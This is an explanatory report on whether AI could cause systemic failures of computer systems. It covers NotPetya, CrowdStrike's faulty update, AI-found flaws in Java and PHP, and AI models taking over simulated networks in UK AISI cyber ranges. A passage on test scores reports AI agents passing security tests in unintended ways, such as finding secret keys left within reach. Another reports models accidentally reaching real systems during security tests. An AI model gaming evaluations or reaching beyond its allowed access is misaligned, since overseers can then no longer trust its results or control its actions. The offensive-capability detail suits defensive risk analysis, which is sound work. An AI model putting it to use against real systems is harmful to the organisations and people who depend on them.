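# Could AI cause widespread failures of computer systems? Evidence and forecasts

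## What makes many computer systems fail at once?

Banks, airlines, hospitals and power companies depend on software that they mostly did not write, and many of them use the same software. One fault can therefore stop hundreds of organisations on the same morning. A *systemic failure* hits many organisations or an essential service at once, because they share a component or depend on one another. Insurers and security officials worried about such failures well before modern AI. The wider public became alarmed in 2026, when AI models could find and exploit flaws in old software quickly and cheaply, and AI was also writing and running a growing share of new software. Systemic failures happen in much the same way with or without AI. The NotPetya attack of 2017 and the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 show clearly how they happen, and AI played no part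 in either.

A very large failure is not necessarily systemic. On 4 October 2021, billions of people lost Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for about six hours. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) traces the outage to one wrong command during routine maintenance. A bug in a checking tool let the command through, and it disconnected all of the company's data centres. On a strict reading, this was a failure at a single firm, because the fault lay in one company's systems and stopped that company's services. Forscey and colleagues still use it to illustrate systemic risk, partly because many small businesses relied on Facebook every day. When enough people depend on one firm, it is hard to separate a failure at that firm from a systemic one.

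There is no agreed definition of a systemic cyber event. The US cybersecurity agency CISA looks at harm to the United States, and the European Systemic Risk Board at harm that starts in finance and threatens the wider economy. Many insurers ask whether so many customers would claim at once that nobody could insure the loss. The definition matters for forecasts because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the first systemic event has already happened. Reports from the Swiss Re Institute in 2017 and the EastWest Institute in 2019 stated that no cyber event had yet been systemic, while the analytics firm Cyberhedge described the breach of the software maker SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020, as systemic.

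### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. A *patch* is a software change that repairs a flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that someone uses or reveals before a fix exists.

Log4j, an obscure utility inside millions, perhaps billions, of devices and business systems, had all of these within a few weeks. In November 2021 Chinese researchers disclosed a vulnerability in it that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. According to Forscey and colleagues, the volunteers who maintained the program took two weeks to release a patch, and the hacking had begun by then. Two more patches followed as more holes turned up. Organisations struggled to apply the patches because Log4j was often buried under layers of other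 software.

Patches help least on a *legacy system*, an old system still in use that is hard to change, test or replace. An available patch may go uninstalled for years. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of NotPetya's economic effects, notes that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting the software they rely on. The fear is reasonable, since an update can itself bring a system down.

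### Common-mode and cascading failure

A *common-mode failure* is the simultaneous failure of many systems because they contain the same faulty part. Many organisations install the same component, and its fault does nothing for months or years. Then something triggers the fault in every copy at about the same time, such as an exploit, an unusual input or a date (the fear behind the year 2000 problem). No system has to infect or overload another. Forscey and colleagues call this "contagion", and other writers call it "common-cause failure".

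In a *cascading failure*, one system's breakdown overloads or disables the next. Columbia University's international affairs school (Columbia SIPA, 2020) compares it to falling dominoes and gives the attack on Dyn as the best example. Dyn ran an important piece of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. In 2016 criminals flooded it with junk traffic from a network of hijacked machines, and people could no longer reach Twitter or PayPal, although the criminals had targeted neither. How far a cascade spreads depends on how much backup capacity firms have. A firm with a second supplier or a workable paper procedure can cope without a system for a while instead of passing the disruption on to its customers.

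Welburn and Strong (2021), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, also allow for many systems failing independently of one another. Such failures seldom add up to a disaster. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month. On average, ten fail each month. Six might fail in one month and fifteen in another, but thirty or more would fail only about once in five million months. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same month is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

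Now suppose that the organisations never fail independently, but all run one shared component with a 1% chance of failing each month. The average is still ten failures a month (1% of 1,000), but all 1,000 organisations fail together in one month out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other months.

The damage in that month is probably worse than a hundred times the damage of an ordinary one, because no unaffected organisation is left to lend staff or equipment. The risk is also easy to miss in a short record, since the group with the shared component has about an 89% chance (0.99 to the twelfth power) of going a full year without any failure. In a one-year comparison, that group would usually look safer than the other. Over ten years, its chance of at least one total failure is about 70%. Real dependence lies between these extremes, since not every organisation runs the component and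 not every copy fails.

### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, but the attackers behind NotPetya aimed to destroy and had set up no way to keep track of keys.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the NotPetya attack to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms across Ukraine used for their tax reports. The attackers broke into the M.E.Doc systems and hid a back door in an update that went out on 22 June 2017, which customers then installed. On 27 June the attackers set off the malware, and it spread through each victim's network using two tools. EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked in April, opened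 Windows machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had already released. Mimikatz then collected administrators' passwords from the memory of those machines. NotPetya could use the passwords to enter patched machines too, so one unpatched computer could let it spread through an otherwise well-maintained network.

At the Danish shipping company Maersk, the infected update was on a server in the Ukrainian office. An administrator logged in to that server on 26 June, which exposed the credentials that NotPetya needed. The next day the malware spread through the company's network in seven minutes and took down its computers worldwide within about an hour. The damage reached *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Cranes and gates malfunctioned at 17 port terminals. Maersk replaced 49,000 computers, and it took 13 days to restore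 its global applications and several weeks to restore the rest.

NotPetya infected systems in at least 65 countries, though three quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine. In Ukraine, it interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro, according to EuRepoC (2023), a research group that catalogues cyber incidents. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

All of these direct infections were common-mode failures, which spread through a shared tax program and then through shared weaknesses in Windows networks. The harm then cascaded to the infected companies' customers. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the malware had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck, and used a database of supplier relationships to trace the harm to their customers. The eight companies reported a total of about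 $1.8 billion in costs. Their customers lost a further $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate, four times as much, and the losses fell mostly on customers with few alternative suppliers.

Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, so the cascade seems to have stopped there. The affected firms kept up investment and employment by drawing on their cash and bank credit lines. The direct and indirect losses in the study add up to about $9 billion, close to the White House figure. The match is partly coincidence, because the study left out Ukrainian firms, hospitals and government agencies, and the full cost may well have been higher.

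### CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors business computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends small files to Falcon that describe new attack techniques, and at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a faulty one.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a template in Falcon defined 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which meant that Falcon accepted anything there and never had to read the value. The new file required Falcon to compare the 21st value, so it read past the end of its list into other memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the fault because they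 also used the wildcard, and the tool that checks such files before release was written on the assumption that 21 values would be supplied. The company also released the file to millions of machines at once, without first trying it on a small group of customers.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It did not affect Mac or Linux computers. The effects were disproportionately large, including thousands of cancelled airline flights, because so many of the affected machines belonged to enterprises that run critical services.

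Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair each one by hand, so recovery times varied widely. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) probed the systems of 2,232 US hospitals from the internet and detected disruption at 759 of them. Of the hospital services whose downtime they report, about 58% came back within six hours and about 8% stayed down for more than 48 hours. Scans from outside cannot show whether staff found a workaround, and more than half of the disrupted services had no clear connection to care. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

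The usual figure for the cost of the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit a quarter of these companies. Six airlines lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers together lost about $36 million. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the total. CIO Dive reported a separate estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, from the risk modeller CyberCube. These are early model results, and Parametrix, which published its own five days after the outage, sells insurance against such events. The $5.4 billion figure also leaves out most of the world's businesses, so it isn't comparable with the $10 billion figure for NotPetya.

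In both cases the fault reached customers through an update channel they had good reason to trust. A firm that delays updates stays open to known exploits, as NotPetya's victims were to EternalBlue, but accepting every update at once leaves it with no protection against a bad one.

### Where AI comes in

AI could cause or worsen failures like these in several ways. Attackers could use it to find vulnerabilities in widely shared software and write the exploits. If AI finds many flaws quickly, defenders could rush out patches that break working systems. AI that writes code or operates systems could make a faulty change. Many organisations could lose access to the same AI provider on the same day. AI could also help break an encryption method that nearly every system relies on.

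Financial authorities already take the danger from attacks seriously. In an August letter to finance ministers, the Financial Stability Board, or FSB (2026), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, warned that frontier AI could materially alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. The letter also cited a British warning about organisations that cannot keep pace with faster patching. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth also mentioned hurried repairs when she wrote about the outages of November 2026, in a thread that Menon reposted.

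Dependence on a single AI provider can be hard to spot. University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a joint report with Zurich Insurance Group on AI systems that look independent but share weaknesses. Products from two vendors may run on the same model or in the same cloud. Even products with no common supplier may make the same bad decision because their developers used similar data or assumptions. The report makes a good case that shared weaknesses can make systems fail together. However, Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the research rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

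People who say that AI caused an outage can mean different things. AI is the *direct cause* when an AI system takes the step that breaks the service, for example when an AI agent deletes a database or an attacker's AI agent breaks in and shuts the system down. AI is a *contributing cause* when a person or an ordinary program takes that step, but AI made the failure likelier, faster or larger. For example, engineers might skip a test because AI has found more flaws than they can patch in time. AI is a *mere coincidence* when the failure would have happened the same way without it, as in CrowdStrike's outage. Falcon contains AI models, but the faulty file held matching rules written by the company's engineers, which CrowdStrike describes as "separate and distinct" from the AI.

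Contribution is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose that pressure to patch quickly raises the monthly chance of failure from 1% to 2% for the component shared by the 1,000 organisations. AI would then have doubled the expected damage. Yet when the component fails, there is a 50% chance that it would have held without the pressure, and the engineers who investigate may find only a bad update. The chance of at least one failure in a year rises from about 11% to about 22%, so one year with a failure is weak evidence that the risk has changed. Better evidence would require data from many outages, or records that show why the engineers were rushing.

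## How well can AI find and exploit flaws in existing software?

By the end of 2026, the best AI models could find serious vulnerabilities in software that specialists had maintained for decades, and could often write working exploits for them with little human help. In tests, they had also taken over simulated company networks from start to finish. There is much less evidence that they could do this to real networks with people defending them.

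### How a model searches code

A language model searches for flaws inside a *harness*, a program that gives it files to read and tools to run. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a harness that maps the code, starts many copies of the model on different parts of it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another tool picks out the places an attacker would be likely to try, so that the model looks there first.

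Within each part, the model looks for assumptions that an outsider could break. A programmer may have assumed that a message never exceeds a certain length, or that nobody can reach a function without logging in. A broken assumption also caused the CrowdStrike outage. Older tools search for such mistakes by matching known bad patterns or feeding a program random input. A language model can also read the comments and neighbouring files to work out what the programmer intended, which helps it find flaws that fit no known pattern.

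The model then tests the suspected flaw by running the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. Codex Security, an OpenAI tool, tests possible exploits this way and drafts a patch if the flaw is real, according to HEAL Security. Without such a test, a model may describe a nonexistent flaw in the same confident terms as a real one.

Anthropic reported that its strongest model could analyse closed-source programs without the source code and build exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. Both abilities matter for legacy systems, whose owners may have lost the source code or be unable to install patches.

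Many flaws turn up in old code largely because few people ever read it closely. Expert time is expensive, and working code attracts little attention. Foojay's *AI Found the Bugs. Who's Patching Your EOL Java Code?* mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Much old code is also written in languages such as C, in which programmers manage memory by hand and a small mistake can let one piece of data overwrite another.

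Software also keeps features that are no longer needed. *Java4Shell* (2026), by the security firm Calif, describes a flaw dating from 1997 that the firm had found in Squid, a program that relays web traffic. The flaw was in the code for an old file-transfer method that hardly anyone still uses.

Flaws like these have built up over decades, so the first model able to read everything will find an unusually large number of them. The rate of discovery may fall once models have read the oldest code carefully, unless new code adds flaws just as fast.

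### From a reported flaw to a successful attack

A *reported* flaw is only a claim that something is wrong. It is *confirmed* when someone reproduces it, and *usable* when someone shows that an attacker could reach it in practice and gain something from it. Many confirmed flaws never become usable because the faulty code never handles outside data or another protection limits the damage.

A successful attack on a defended network takes much more than one usable flaw. The attacker usually has to get in, obtain passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the target before anyone notices and shuts off access. To cause a systemic failure, the attacker would have to breach many organisations at about the same time, or breach one supplier that they share, as the NotPetya attackers did.

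### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because the company had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the rate of false alarms better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't easily check most of these figures, because the partners keep the details secret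 until users have installed the patches.

Anthropic's scan of open-source software is better evidence because outside firms checked many of its findings. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By 22 May, six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

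About 9% of the assessed reports were false alarms, and another 28% described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic extrapolated to nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the whole set, assuming that the unchecked reports are as reliable as the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true total would be lower. Even half that total would be a large number of serious flaws in software that other programs depend on.

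Far fewer flaws had been fixed. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, the people who look after the projects, and they had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for disclosure. For flaws of every severity, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 1,596 disclosed and 97 fixed. Fixes were few partly because many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for preparing them, and some patches come out without any announcement. But several maintainers also told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

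These totals count confirmed flaws, some of which may not be exploitable. But Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and built an exploit for it. The exploit would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine. The developers have since patched the flaw. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

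### The Java flaw of November 2026

The Glasswing finds came from a restricted model and a large programme. On 17 November 2026, a month after disclosing serious flaws in the web language PHP, Calif reported that one researcher had used an OpenAI tool to find a flaw in OpenJDK, the most popular software for running Java programs. Banks, airlines and telephone companies rely on Java, and Calif says 90% of the 500 largest US companies use it. A fault in OpenJDK could cause a common-mode failure on a very large scale.

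*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a flaw that Calif's researcher Quang Luong found while auditing OpenJDK with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Luong took an hour to find the flaw and two more to write the first working exploit, using less than $200 worth of AI. The flaw was in a decoder that turns text back into binary data. Certain malformed input made the decoder write past the end of the memory set aside for it. On its own this usually crashes the program, but Calif showed that a careful attacker could sometimes take control of the server instead. Calif took control without a password in six widely used products, including the login system Keycloak.

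The decoder had reached Java 17 in January 2023, according to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026), so the flaw had gone unnoticed there for almost four years in some of the world's most widely used software.

The $200 doesn't cover Luong's time or experience, which included earlier work on a difficult memory flaw in a phone. It is also the cost of a successful search, and the average cost per flaw would have to include searches that found nothing. Calif's staff worked out strategies for exploiting the flaw and directed AI agents to apply them. The agents then built most of the later exploits almost on their own. Calif calls this combination of person and machine a "centaur hacker".

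The flaw was harder to exploit than the headlines suggested. It affects only servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) notes that the standard editions of Java 8 and 11 are safe, which spares many legacy systems. No single exploit works everywhere, so an attacker must adapt the method to each product. Greig's *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (2026) reports that Calif rated the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, while Oracle, which released a patch the same day, rated it 8.1.

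Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported exploitation attempts within two days but no confirmed success, and CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation on 30 November. These reports concern attempts to break in, but someone who wants only to stop a service may just need to cause the crash, which CISA also warned about.

Test scores also suggest that exploiting a new flaw is harder than exploiting a familiar one. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones during training. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do with a new flaw, and it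 is still a high success rate for an attacker who can easily try many flaws.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which researchers test attackers, including AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives a model a starting point and a goal in one of these networks and leaves it to work alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

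Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy.

| When in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
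| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in the spring, in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news and three of ten according to Yellow. A difference of one success in ten means little, and even Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. The December results are much clearer, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

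The Zero Energy cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate sections for the company's offices, network management and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors each computer for attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The designers deliberately planted no way in for the attacker to find, although many ranges include one. The models started with a machine connected to the network and no company passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

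The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

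Some of the test conditions made the task easier. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked any patches released since September. The router mistake can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

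In other respects a real company might be easier to attack, because Zero Energy had no legacy systems and no staff to trick. AISI also thinks the models could have performed better with a larger budget or a human guide. But Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services, so success there may not carry over.

No security team was watching the network, and no person or AI responded to alarms. Over a 15-hour attack, one alert employee could disconnect the intruder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's outside evaluation, gives some reason to think that defenders would make such attacks harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the evaluation's individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws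 but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

But real defenders often miss intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which hackers working for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained broad control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Tests on simulated networks without defenders therefore overstate the danger to a well-run organisation, but may fairly represent the danger to one that doesn't monitor its security alerts.

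AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that the public version of Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, but OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, but only in a simulation.

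### Objections from maintainers and security researchers

Many maintainers first encountered AI bug hunting through false reports. People with little expertise asked a chatbot to find flaws and submitted whatever it produced, and volunteers had to spend hours showing that the flaws did not exist. Anthropic acknowledges this "deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports" and says it is why reviewers reproduce most of the flaws it finds before reporting them to maintainers. It skips that step when maintainers ask for the raw reports, as they had for 1,129 flaws by May.

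Models have become better at telling real flaws from false ones, at least in small tests. PT Security's *AI Code Review* describes a test in which more than 25 models examined a piece of code that looked vulnerable but was safe. GPT-5.4 and all Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly classified it as vulnerable, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was safe. A single piece of code is weak evidence, but the 90.6% confirmation rate for Mythos Preview's serious findings also suggests that models have improved.

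A report of a real flaw can also waste time if someone else has already reported or fixed it. Anthropic's reviewers check for existing fixes before they contact a maintainer, but duplicates will probably become more common as more people run similar models on the same popular projects. Duplicates are also worrying because if two defenders independently find the same flaw with AI, an attacker could well find it too.

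Security researchers have also questioned the test scores. PentesterLab (2026) relays a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery, which had repeatedly seen AI agents pass its internal tests in unintended ways, such as by finding secret keys that the testers had left within reach. A score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model found the flaw or just the answer. The router mistake in Zero Energy raises a similar doubt, although a real attacker would use such a mistake too. AISI reduced the problem by examining how the models reached the goal and publishing the error.

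A Foojay writer spent weeks checking claims about AI and vulnerabilities and found plenty of hype, but still considered the remaining numbers a serious problem. A stronger objection is that attacks have not increased nearly as much as discoveries. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the head of the NCSC said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, yet experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation.

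Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using weaknesses that were already well known. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Attackers may not bother with expensive new flaws while simple methods still work. The low number of attacks using AI-found flaws is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot find usable ones.

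### How soon open-weight models will catch up

Refusals and account bans work only while a company controls access to its model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models already help attackers. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. Small models can also do parts of the defenders' work. PT Security reports that GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, correctly classified as safe some code that several larger models had flagged as vulnerable. Judging a short piece of code is much easier than finding a single flaw in millions of lines or completing a 15-hour attack.

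The range results in the table all come from closed models, so they do not show how far behind open models are. Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was short. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks of it, and in May Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models "soon". IQ.wiki's *Project Glasswing* quotes a warning, made around the project's launch, to prepare for such abilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months". Counted from April 2026, those dates are October 2026, April 2027 and April 2028.

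A reasonable guess is that an open-weight model will match the original Mythos Preview some time in 2027, though it could happen sooner. If open-weight models lag closed ones by about a year, one would be able to do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy around the end of 2027. By then, defenders would have had about a year since the AISI result to prepare for attackers using a model that no company can switch off.

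## What happened when AI helped find critical flaws in PHP?

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. The episode, known as PHP2Shell, is the closest event so far to a test of whether one AI-found flaw could bring down much of the web. The web stayed up, and although attackers made millions of attempts, by the end of October there was public evidence of break-ins on only about 25 machines, excluding researchers' decoys. Most of the websites that went offline did so because their operators switched them off.

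### What the flaws allowed

When someone visits a site built with PHP, the web server runs PHP code to assemble the page. WordPress, the most popular software for running websites, works this way. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of all websites use PHP. These estimates count an abandoned blog the same as a bank's website. They also leave out firewalls and other equipment that contain PHP, though its use there turned out to matter.

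According to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), both flaws were *use-after-free* errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. They arose when a fatal error, such as running out of memory, stopped PHP mid-request and left some of its data in an unsafe state. An attacker who provoked such an error in the right way could run commands on the server without a password.

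The Hacker News explained that the flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure. The danger was greatest on servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server through a component called mod_php, because the attack worked there before any of the site's code ran. The flaws affected every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) pointed out that updating WordPress did not help. Someone had to update PHP on the server, and on many sites only the hosting company can do that.

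### An old bug that nobody had exploited

Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack a server by making PHP exceed its memory limit. Esser didn't publish the exploit because he thought the flaw was too dangerous. In 2020, someone reported that very long variables could use up PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind. The problem seemed minor, and little came of the report.

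The security firm Quarkslab found the same memory problem in 2024, during a two-month audit of PHP. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts of the code because the budget was limited. They found 27 vulnerabilities but still judged the code favourably, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Calif writes that the memory problem went unfixed because nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it.

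That was a defensible choice in 2024. A small team with a long list of bugs has to start with the ones that attackers can use, and an expert might need weeks to find out whether an odd crash is exploitable. AI makes the choice much riskier. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said that frontier models had made it substantially easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit, Cross reported. Other projects have presumably shelved bugs for the same reason and now need to review those decisions.

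Calif began its own audit of PHP at the end of July 2026, through an OpenAI programme that funds security work on open-source software. The team did not expect to find anything critical, because other researchers and AI labs had already examined PHP extensively with AI. But within a few days, by asking questions based on Esser's old findings, the team had found the components of an attack on WordPress. It then found two better variants, which led to reliable exploits against both common ways of running PHP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that getting from the old bug to working exploits took two weeks.

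*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disagreement over who deserves credit for the find. Calif had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI presented the find as proof that AI can catch flaws of this size before criminals do. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The earlier AI audits that found nothing support Calif's view. But people had looked at this bug in 2020 and again in 2024 without producing an exploit, so expertise alone had not been enough.

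The model Calif used, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on AISI's Zero Energy range. A model can evidently help an expert find a flaw that affects most of the web even if it can't take over a hardened network by itself. Wiz also found both flaws independently a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool.

### The leak and the shutdowns

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies that worked on the PHP flaws for two months. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while firms such as Cloudflare prepared protections. The plan was to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public announcement, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026).

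Details leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned disclosure. PHP released its patches at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon recorded the first attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second possibility is quite plausible, because two teams of defenders had already found them with widely available models.

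Other early attempts do fit the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a network of *honeypots*, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. The first suspicious request reached the network late on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patches came out.

During those hours, most site owners knew that a serious flaw existed but had no patch to install. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that the EU's cyber agency CERT-EU and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline, and that many did. The Dutch cyber agency took down its own website. Banks and airlines in Japan suspended services, Constantin also reported. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, stressed that this downtime was a precaution and not a sign that anyone had hacked the sites.

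Even so, the shutdowns resembled a common-mode failure in one way, because many organisations stopped serving the public on the same day after relying on the same faulty software. But people chose to shut these systems down and could restart them as soon as they had patched them, whereas after CrowdStrike's faulty update, technicians had to repair crashed machines one at a time.

### What attackers achieved

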